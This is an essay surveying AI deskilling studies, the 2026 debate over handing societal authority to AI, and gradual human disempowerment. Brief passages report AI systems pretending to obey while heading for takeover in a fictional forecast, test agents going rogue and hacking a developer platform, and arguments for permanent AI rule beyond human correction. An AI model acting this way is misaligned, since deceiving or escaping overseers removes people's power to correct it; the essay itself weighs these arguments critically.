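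Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
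| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial can't rule out an effect like the Polish one, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. AI also hadn't helped these doctors, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

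Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the harm may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection rates without AI held steady over three years, although doctors tend to improve with time.

A loss of skill would matter less to patients if the AI were always available. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% when doctors worked without it. But hospitals sometimes stop using these systems. Zhou's hospital tested one for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it.

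### From personal dependence to weaker democracy

These studies tested people on fractions, code and colonoscopies. People who skip a fraction problem after 15 minutes with a chatbot may still think hard about whom to vote for. To connect the results with weaker democracy, researchers would have to show that years of relying on AI make people worse at judging political questions, that this happens to a large part of the public or to people in important positions, and that governments become less accountable as a result. Nobody has shown this. Liu and colleagues describe their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but also say there is little evidence on how such slow risks would unfold.

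Tocqueville feared that people who no longer manage their own small affairs would become bad at choosing their rulers, and relying on AI might have a similar effect. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study had stopped managing their small affairs, including a group who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. But cases this severe were rare, and many of these people were in distress, so the AI may not have caused their dependence.

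Sharma and colleagues suggest a different connection, through work. They expect people who use AI to compete with people who do not before AI systems compete with people directly. For example, one journalist might write her own articles while another publishes whatever her AI assistant drafts and produces four times as many. If editors hire more people like the second, the news will reflect journalists' own thinking less and less, even if readers' judgement is as good as ever. This idea is also untested, although researchers could observe most of its steps.

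A shortage of experts may be a more serious danger than a general decline in judgement. Democracies have always managed with many inattentive voters, but they need some auditors, judges, scientists and journalists who can tell when an official answer is wrong. Fan cites economists who have modelled how automating junior tasks could remove the work beginners learn from. If firms and public bodies hire fewer beginners, or have them supervise AI from their first day, the shortage might not appear until today's experts retire. The Norwegian trial is mildly reassuring, because after using AI for a period, the inexperienced doctors were no worse at working without it.

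Relying on AI could also make people better citizens. Most voters have never read a government budget, and someone who asks an assistant to explain one probably gains more understanding than she loses. But because AI can answer so many kinds of question, she could come to depend on one source for advice on her work, health, relationships and politics.

Oberman's results apply to one person and one adviser, and Oberman does not claim they hold for a society. In the model, a fixed limit on the adviser's influence protects the person only if the adviser cannot change it. In a society, people would have to set and enforce that limit, and by then they might already be relying on AI advisers.

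## Should people hand authority to an AI that decides better?

Someone who relies too heavily on an AI adviser can still, in principle, stop following its advice. Some people in and around the AI industry expect humanity to give up that option and put AI systems permanently in charge of society, and a few of them would welcome it. They reason that whoever makes the best decisions should have the authority to make them, and that AI will soon decide better than people do.

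The debate often confuses giving an AI a task with letting it make decisions under authority that people can withdraw, or with giving it permanent authority. Suppose a dry region has to share its water between farms and towns. Its council could have an AI system run the pumps. It could let the system decide each week how much water every farm gets, within limits the council sets, and keep the power to withdraw that authority. Or it could permanently give the system control of the reservoirs and the power to overrule the council. If people also did this with their courts, armies and budgets, it would be a handover, a deliberate transfer of lasting authority over society from people to AI systems.

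The council may be wrong about which of these it has chosen. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an online essay, predicts that people will have no choice but to trust AI systems before those systems make all the important decisions, possibly long before. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast that the essay discusses, by about September 2027 the AI systems are already on course to take over, though they still pretend to obey. A council might also keep the legal right to switch the system off but no longer employ anyone who can run the pumps. A reader's comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* makes the general point that institutions can remain formally intact after losing the competence to take back control.

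### A dispute among AI companies

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will become better than people at running companies and governments, and will therefore end up running them. Ball said insiders agree on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An adapted version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), appeared on OpenAI's website in November as a personal view.

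Ball despises this consensus and thinks its adherents overestimate how quickly AI displaces people. Ball argued that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about the speed of displacement, but it is little help in predicting how far displacement will eventually go. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI start to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

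The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard similar views during her first three weeks in San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared human extinction more. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

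Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defended handover in an October essay, *Against Against Handover*. According to *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026), he distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as ruler of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that well-designed AI rulers might serve those interests best. Of the five versions Alexander describes, he seems to prefer "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI is fully aligned.

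Nobody has measured how common these views are. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The figure seems to come from her conversations, not from a survey. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) repeated the figure in December but described it as the share who support handover. The man Teslo quotes would fit the original description but not this one.

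The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view or what the sources stood to gain. Anthropic replied that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quoted an old company slide describing Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

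Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be worth the loss of self-determination even if it were more efficient. He distinguished rule by AI from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours many such uses, though he would slow or stop some.

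The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks, some of which are ambiguous. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He could have meant tasks, or decisions that people can take back. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse than AI would. But his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Systems that set everyone's income would have something close to governing power unless somebody could overrule them. Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, partly because of more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. One co-founder,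 Tom Brown, spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff", according to Parekh.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that their companies compete with Anthropic, which had gone public the week before and whose shares fell below their offer price on the day of the quarrel. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that act on people's behalf. But these executives' statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do with a superintelligent system.

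### The case for handing over

Supporters of handing authority to AI often begin with self-driving cars. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If AI drivers halved that number, a country that kept human drivers to preserve human control would be allowing deaths it could have prevented. Supporters argue that once AI can also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

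The example makes a good case for letting AI perform tasks. Researchers can count crashes per mile, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better. A city that regrets its choice can license human drivers again. The passenger also still chooses the destination, while much of politics is about choosing goals. An AI system might predict better than any minister how many lives a lower speed limit would save and how many hours it would add to people's journeys, but prediction alone can't settle how many hours a life is worth. Even if a superintelligence understood what people want better than they do, as supporters could argue, people want incompatible things, and any way of combining their wishes gives some of them more weight than others.

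Regulators can also test driverless cars on a few streets first, but a permanent transfer of government to an AI can't be tested this way, because any trial would be temporary.

Supporters of a handover also cite the terrible record of human government. Governments protected the Atlantic slave trade, organised the Holocaust and caused a famine that killed tens of millions in China around 1960. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a forum post, compares an AI takeover with one by a person who uses AI to seize power. It describes today's AI systems as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, which few people would say of a typical dictator. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make horrendous moral errors.

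In each of those historical cases, however, the victims had no power to remove their rulers. The record therefore counts against unaccountable power at least as much as against human power, and after a handover nobody could hold the AI to account. AI systems are not reliably kind either. The Harvard Crimson reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Even an AI's good behavior while people can retrain it or switch it off is imperfect evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

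Forethought's essay also responds to the worry that handing authority to AI would disenfranchise people. It argues that keeping authority in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings, because large numbers of digital minds may come to exist without rights. It considers giving AI systems basic political rights a promising proposal. The argument about disenfranchisement depends on whether AI systems can have experiences or interests, which nobody knows. Even if they can, and they deserve a vote, it doesn't follow that they should have authority over everyone else.

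Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has argued that a peaceful decline in human power could be good, as the decline of the aristocracy was. Many of England's landed families stayed comfortable after losing their dominance, and almost everybody else gained. People might likewise become a richer but less powerful part of a society in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. On this view, regretting that change would be like an aristocrat regretting the extension of the vote. The change would not require anyone to install a ruler.

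The comparison with the aristocracy works best if AI systems matter morally. The aristocracy's decline was good mainly because millions of powerless people gained a say and a better life. If AI systems experience nothing, they gain nothing from taking power. People might still benefit from better decisions, but then Barnett's case depends on the argument about self-driving cars.

The aristocrats also remained citizens after losing their privileges, and a duke's vote now counts the same as a cleaner's. Humans might not keep even an equal share of power with AI systems, because software is easy to copy. If 800 billion AI systems and 8 billion people each had one vote, people would have about 1% of the votes and would depend on the AI systems' goodwill.

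### Do the critics have an alternative?

Someone might reject all of these arguments and still accept handover because every other option seemed worse. Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks critics have not offered a stable alternative. He thinks every approach he has seen would either collapse or lead to something worse, except not building superintelligent AI. In his view, most company leaders realise that handover is deeply unwelcome but have no better plan, and hope that people and wiser AI systems will find one.

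Alternatives to handing over authority might be unstable. A country that makes its AI systems wait for human approval may fall behind rivals that do not. If one government or company prevents everybody else from building such systems, the few people who run it become enormously powerful. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests using AI to monitor AI, so that well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones and people stay in control. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but says it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set one. Proposals from Ball and others for keeping people in charge of institutions would also have to be stable.

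Mowshowitz's argument is about what is feasible, so even if it succeeds, it does not show that handover is good. He also reaches his conclusion by ruling out alternatives, and researchers have been looking for those for only a few years. Not building such an AI remains an option. Teslo says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own, which suggests they think stopping is possible. If everyone in the industry treats handover as inevitable, few will try to prevent it, which may help bring it about.

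### Would a kind ruler leave people free?

If engineers succeed and the AI in charge is competent and kind, people under its rule could be very free, on one old view of freedom. Hobbes, and later Jeremy Bentham, understood freedom as the absence of interference, so a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she might want to do. One of Alexander's five versions is "Night Watchman", the usual name for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI that did only this would interfere with the average citizen less than her local council does now.

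Pettit thinks this view leaves something out, and he illustrates the omission with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a bank manager, adores his wife, Nora, and lets her do nearly everything she likes. But the law and customs of nineteenth-century Norway would let him forbid much more than he does. Nora can do as she likes only because Torvald lets her, and she would have little recourse if his mood changed. Pettit considers this domination, and he thinks a person is free only if she lives without it. An all-powerful AI that adored humanity would put everyone in Nora's position.

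Critics of Pettit reply that possible interference matters only in proportion to its likelihood. If Torvald would interfere one day in a thousand, Nora is slightly less free than if he never would. Engineers might one day show that an AI ruler was less likely to abuse its power than any human government in history. Critics also argue that everyone is dominated in Pettit's sense, since enough of a person's neighbours could always band together against her.

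The point about neighbours seems weaker, because they would have to organise and others could resist them, whereas an all-powerful ruler needs no one's help. The point about likelihood is more serious. Torvald can change his mind, but an AI whose values are fixed so firmly that it could never want to mistreat anyone may have no power to interfere "at will". Living under it may be more like living under the laws of nature than under a master. But somebody chose those values, and anyone who can still alter them has Torvald's power. If nobody can alter them, the engineers who set them in, say, 2035 have decided how everyone born later must live.

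Pettit's test allows powerful governments, provided that the people under them share control. So the council may let an AI system allocate the water as long as the council can really withdraw that permission. The test rules out giving the AI authority that the council can't take back, however kind the AI is.

### When the machine gets the results

Besides freedom, people might lose the chance to do things themselves. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted. Floating in a tank, she would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse a lifetime in the machine, because they want to do things, not only feel as if they had done them.

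Life under a kind AI ruler would differ from life in Nozick's experience machine, since the friends, the meals and the medicine would be real. His less famous "result machine" is a closer comparison. It produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced herself. If she would have written a novel, the novel exists and people read it, but she did not write it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines.

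*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), an essay against the futures that Alexander and Amodei describe, gives a small example. A friend of Zhou's who had never competed at the video game Pokémon Blue asked Claude to beat its fastest computer-assisted run, and after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record. The record is genuine, but it is hard to say what he achieved.

Nozick's point, however, applies most strongly to activities that are valuable partly because people do them themselves, such as raising children, writing songs and perhaps running a town. It gives people a reason to keep those activities, but not cancer research, since a patient with a tumour wants it gone and seldom minds who removes it. An AI ruler might well leave such activities to people, but they would then be doing them with its permission.

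Reactions to the experience machine also depend on whether people imagine starting inside or outside it. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the resistance to the machine may therefore be attachment to a familiar life, and people who grew up under AI rule might be just as attached to theirs.

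### Can contented people be wrong?

This attachment makes it risky to judge AI rule by asking its subjects whether they like it. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen, among others, have argued that people do the same with important parts of their lives. Someone who has been poor or subordinate for decades may stop wanting what she can't have and say she is content, but this does not show she is well off. Citizens who had never been able to change a law might lose interest in changing one.

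Adapting to a loss is often sensible, though. A woman who goes blind and discovers a love of music is not deceiving herself. Elster distinguished people who deliberately change their desires from people whose desires shift without their noticing, but the difference is hard to observe from outside. It is easier to offer people what they lost and see whether they take it. If citizens regained real power over their budget and left it to the AI anyway, their contentment would look more genuine. After a permanent handover, this test could happen only if the ruler allowed it.

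The suspicion also applies to people today. They have never had the option of a wise and incorruptible ruler, so they may have learned to value self-government because they had to govern themselves. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that Silicon Valley considers utopian, and the respondents did not see those futures as positive. That is a good reason not to impose such a future on them, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would feel after living in one.

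### Does democracy matter apart from its results?

Some philosophers value democracy only for the results it produces. If they are right, people should replace it when another system would produce better ones. Others think democracy also matters because it gives people equal standing. When every adult has one vote, no one's judgement alone settles what her neighbours must do. British women who campaigned for the vote before 1918 wanted better laws, but they also objected to a system that ranked them below men.

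The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that democracy is justified largely because it prevents some people from standing above others. An AI ruler complicates this argument because it could treat all human beings alike, leaving a billionaire and a cleaner equally without a say. Since the AI isn't a person, its rule might appear to avoid placing some people above others.

If people hand authority to an AI that is a tool for carrying out values it was given, the people who chose those values stand above the rest. If the AI has aims and judgement of its own, it stands above everybody. Perhaps all of humanity could choose the AI's values, with an equal vote for each person. This would respect people's equality at the time of the vote, but not the equality of those who were born later or changed their minds.

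Preserving equal standing can't justify unlimited harm. If AI rule would prevent a war that would kill a hundred million people, few would say that keeping everyone else's vote justified those deaths. A defender of democracy would have to show that people could prevent the war without giving up control permanently, for example by letting an AI system manage a crisis under a mandate that expires.

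### Who would correct the ruler's mistakes?

A more practical objection, which does not depend on any view about freedom or equality, is that any ruler will make mistakes, and people need some power over the ruler to make it correct those mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists should ask how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. On this view, elections need to let voters remove a bad government, but they do not need to produce the best one.

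Mistakes about values may be the hardest to notice. If Americans in 1800 had built an AI that enforced the values of those in power, it might have kept slavery going long after 1865. Supporters of handing authority to AI can reply that a reflective AI would have realized that slavery was wrong. It might have, but people who could neither follow its reasoning nor overrule it would have had no way to tell whether its values were improving or just changing.

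An invented example shows when the power to dismiss a ruler is worth having. Human government produces 60 units of well-being a year for the next century. An AI ruler produces 100 a year if its values are sound and nothing if they have a hidden flaw. If the handover is permanent, people must keep the AI even if it is flawed. If they can dismiss it, they notice any flaw after ten years and go back to governing themselves. But at that point they might also dismiss a good AI by mistake, for example because a demagogue turned them against it.

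If the chance that the AI is flawed is 10%, human rule produces 6,000 units over the century and a permanent handover produces 9,000 on average. A revocable handover produces 9,540 if people never dismiss a good AI and 6,300 if they always do, so it does better than the permanent one as long as the chance of dismissing a good AI is below 17%. That threshold changes a great deal with the chance that the AI is flawed.

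| Chance that the AI has a hidden flaw | Keeping the power to dismiss it is better if the chance of wrongly dismissing a good AI is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 64% |

Someone would therefore prefer a permanent handover only if she trusted the AI much more than the public. The example gives self-government no value of its own, which favours handover. It also assumes that people would notice the flaw and still be strong enough to act, which favours keeping the power to dismiss the AI. With a 10% chance of a flaw, even people who always dismissed the AI would do slightly better than if they had never used it, because most of them would have had ten good years. This may be why many opponents of handover are happy for AI to make many decisions.

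### Choosing to defer

People already choose to defer to others. Airline passengers leave the flying to pilots. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, partly because politicians would be tempted to cut them before an election. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If people can exercise freedom by limiting their own future choices, then forbidding them to hand authority to an AI also restricts their freedom.

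None of these arrangements is permanent. The passenger can take the train next time, legislators can change the central bank's mandate, and the crew untied Odysseus once the ship had passed the Sirens. A constitution is closer to a handover, because it binds people who never agreed to it, but nearly all constitutions allow amendments. Mill considered the extreme case of a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should not enforce the sale, because the man gives up all his later freedom, and his freedom was the reason for respecting his choice.

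Someone who disagrees with Mill still has to explain how one person could sign away another's future. Voters who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. If 70% of humanity voted to hand over authority permanently, the other 30% would never get another election, and neither would anyone's grandchildren. An AI ruler could give its opponents their own territory, much as Tegmark's benevolent dictator lets people move between sectors with different laws. But they would govern themselves there only as long as the AI chose to respect the border.

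## Would people notice the loss and be able to reverse it?

Opponents of a permanent handover could campaign against it before the date it took effect, but they might never get that chance with a gradual loss. People would have to notice a trend made up of thousands of sensible decisions, agree that it was bad, and still have the means to reverse it.

### Why people might not notice

Each step in the loss of human influence could be small and useful. If a town let software schedule its buses and they ran on time, few passengers would mind that councillors no longer debated the routes. Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to mask the overall loss. In their account, a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so critics would have to explain what was wrong despite these improvements.

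People also judge change against what they remember. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody noticed how much had disappeared over a century. Someone born in 2030 might think that councils have always done little more than comment on an AI system's plans.

Still, people may notice more than this suggests. Landymore (2026) reports in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* that people who let AI do and plan everything for them are already nicknamed "meat proxies". Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, said that many people feel powerless because the problem needs "a whole-of-society approach". People who feel this way have noticed that something is wrong, but they can't fix it alone.

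### How automation could pay for more automation

Democracies rely on their institutions to correct one another. Legislators regulate companies, journalists expose legislators, and voters and customers can punish both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections do not inherently favour human interests, because influence can go in either direction. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and attitudes to smoking.

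Suppose some haulage companies replace their drivers with software. They spend part of the extra profit on lobbyists and part on advertising the fact that driverless lorries crash less often. Voters come to support the idea. The legislature repeals the rule that every lorry must have a human on board, and the companies that had kept drivers because of the rule dismiss them too. Profits rise again. Nobody has lied or broken the law, and the roads are safer, but the drivers' union, which would have paid for a campaign against the next change in the law, has lost most of its members.

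A loop like this doesn't necessarily run out of control. Suppose £1 million of extra profit from automation leads, through lobbying and new laws, to another £500,000. The next round adds £250,000, and the total approaches £2 million. If each round is g times the size of the one before, the total approaches

first gain × 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. A public backlash that reduced g from 1.1 to 0.8 would turn an unlimited process into one that stopped at five times its original size. Nobody has measured g for AI, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is in effect about whether resistance would keep it below 1.

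Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions would be left to rescue the weak ones, because the same incentives affect all of them. For example, a newspaper that had replaced its reporters with AI would be a poor check on a ministry that had done the same with its officials. Individuals also have reasons to adopt AI, and some are even trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with it.

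### When one repair overloads another institution

Attempts to correct the problem could move it elsewhere. If the government replaces the lorry drivers' wages with a monthly payment, it repairs the economic damage, but the drivers then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people must rely on the state to keep acting in their interests when they have less influence over it.

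They see the same difficulty in culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what AI may publish, but this would give it some control over which ideas people encountered, including ideas about the government itself. Citizens might respond by demanding more direct power, such as referendums. That would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion, which the regulation was meant to limit.

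This is a good reason to design repairs carefully, but it doesn't show that repair is hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues say only that attempts can backfire. Several democracies fund broadcasters without letting ministers choose the news. An equal, automatic payment to everyone would similarly limit the government's new power, though somebody would still have to enforce the limits.

### What would make the loss permanent?

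A society that noticed late might still recover at a high price.

| What people have lost | Reversal is costly but possible if | Reversal may be impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| The skills to do the work themselves | Experts, records or AI tutors can still teach them | Nobody remains who can teach the work or check it |
| Basic services that run without AI | People can replace the AI in one service at a time | Services fail as soon as anyone tries to replace it |
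| Control of armed force | Some soldiers, officials or suppliers can still refuse to cooperate | One ruler or AI system commands forces that nobody else can stop |
| Ways to contest decisions | Elections, courts or protests still change some decisions | They no longer change any |

Lost skills can usually be recovered. In the 2000s the United States discovered that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made the material had left. Engineers produced it again after spending years and tens of millions of dollars.

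The last two losses in the table are more dangerous because they prevent people from repairing the others. If a country no longer has people who know how to run its ports, its citizens can vote to train new staff, as long as elections still affect what the government does. But if its ruler commands an automated army and ignores elections, having skilled port workers would do little to help citizens regain control. An AI ruler could also stay in power longer than a human dictator because it would not age.

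A loss can also last a long time because nobody wants to pay to reverse it. Writers on technology use the term lock-in for a situation that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Lock-in often comes from habit, money already spent and the need for everyone to change together, rather than from the merits of the design. Before the American Civil War, the country's railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths. In 1886 the southern railways, which still had their own standard, moved one rail inwards by about three inches along some 11,500 miles of track, most of it in two days. The companies could do this because they all stood to gain and had agreed on a date. An agreement would be much harder to reach if powerful companies profited from society's dependence on AI.

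### The case that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička objects that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse. A realistic account would also include feedback that slows the process, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets warm.

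People react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. For example, workers who blame AI for job cuts caused by bad management may campaign against AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the weavers who opposed machines two centuries ago. Feelings about AI could also draw people to either side, as some grow attached to AI companions and others rebel against machines that tell them what to do.

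Countries would probably respond differently too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects countries to diverge, rather than all undergo the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society so much that it alters the technology's development, perhaps before such AI exists. A prediction that AI will take control might then lead people to prevent it. But expectations can also discourage resistance. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that when executives call advanced AI inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it, investors and researchers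 flock to the executives' companies, and governments hesitate to regulate them.

Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether institutions would correct one another and explain why institutions might fail to. They say much less about strikes, riots or parties that campaign against AI, beyond suggesting that automated security forces could suppress an uprising. Differences between countries are less reassuring if states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, though if even one such state kept up, others could copy it.

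Jedlička also does not claim that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and societies that escaped earlier dangers may simply have been lucky. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, showed in 1978 why such unrest is hard to predict. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, one will join if at least one other person is rioting, one if at least two are, and so on up to 99. The first starts, the second joins, and soon everyone is rioting. But if someone who needs two companions replaces the person who needed one, the first person riots alone. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds, so a society that looks passive may be close to revolt. By the same logic, a government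 might need to do very little to prevent a revolt if AI could identify the few people whom others would follow.

### Would change come slowly enough?

People need time to organise, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to think they will have some in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The researchers call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

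Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

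The evidence is mixed on how quickly AI will change society. Payroll records show no widespread job losses so far, which fits the argument that change will be gradual. But millions of people set up Meta's Muse assistant within weeks, presumably because they didn't need anyone's approval. Governments can also move quickly, as Australia's did when it removed its care assessors' power to overrule an algorithm.

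Slow change may be harder to notice, and it helps only if people use the extra time. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms, including faster drug testing. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. These aims are reasonable, but some of the things that slow AI down also give people a say. A public hearing delays a building project much as a trial delays a drug, and reformers who want faster progress may see both as obstacles.

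### Have Americans noticed?

Polling suggests that most Americans care about how AI develops. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed.

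Many people also want limits on AI development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports support for slowing AI but not for stopping it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half of the voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

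These answers show that people are alarmed about AI, but not necessarily about gradually losing influence. Someone who wants AI "under human control" may be imagining a robot revolt. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose harm by autonomous AI agents. Neither option covered a society losing control without anyone intending harm.

Voters may also struggle to act on their concerns. Most think the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), but 39% of adults in Labow's report trust neither party to handle AI well. The issue could also become partisan. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very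 serious. If that gap widened, some people might support AI mainly because their opponents disliked it.

### From opinion to action

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason ("Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

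The bill is an example of the anticipatory reaction that Jedlička describes, but it has not become law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. It also reports that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which is evidence against the idea that companies always lobby for more automation. Even a successful ban on superintelligence might not prevent a gradual loss, because less capable systems can already screen benefit claims and draft regulations.

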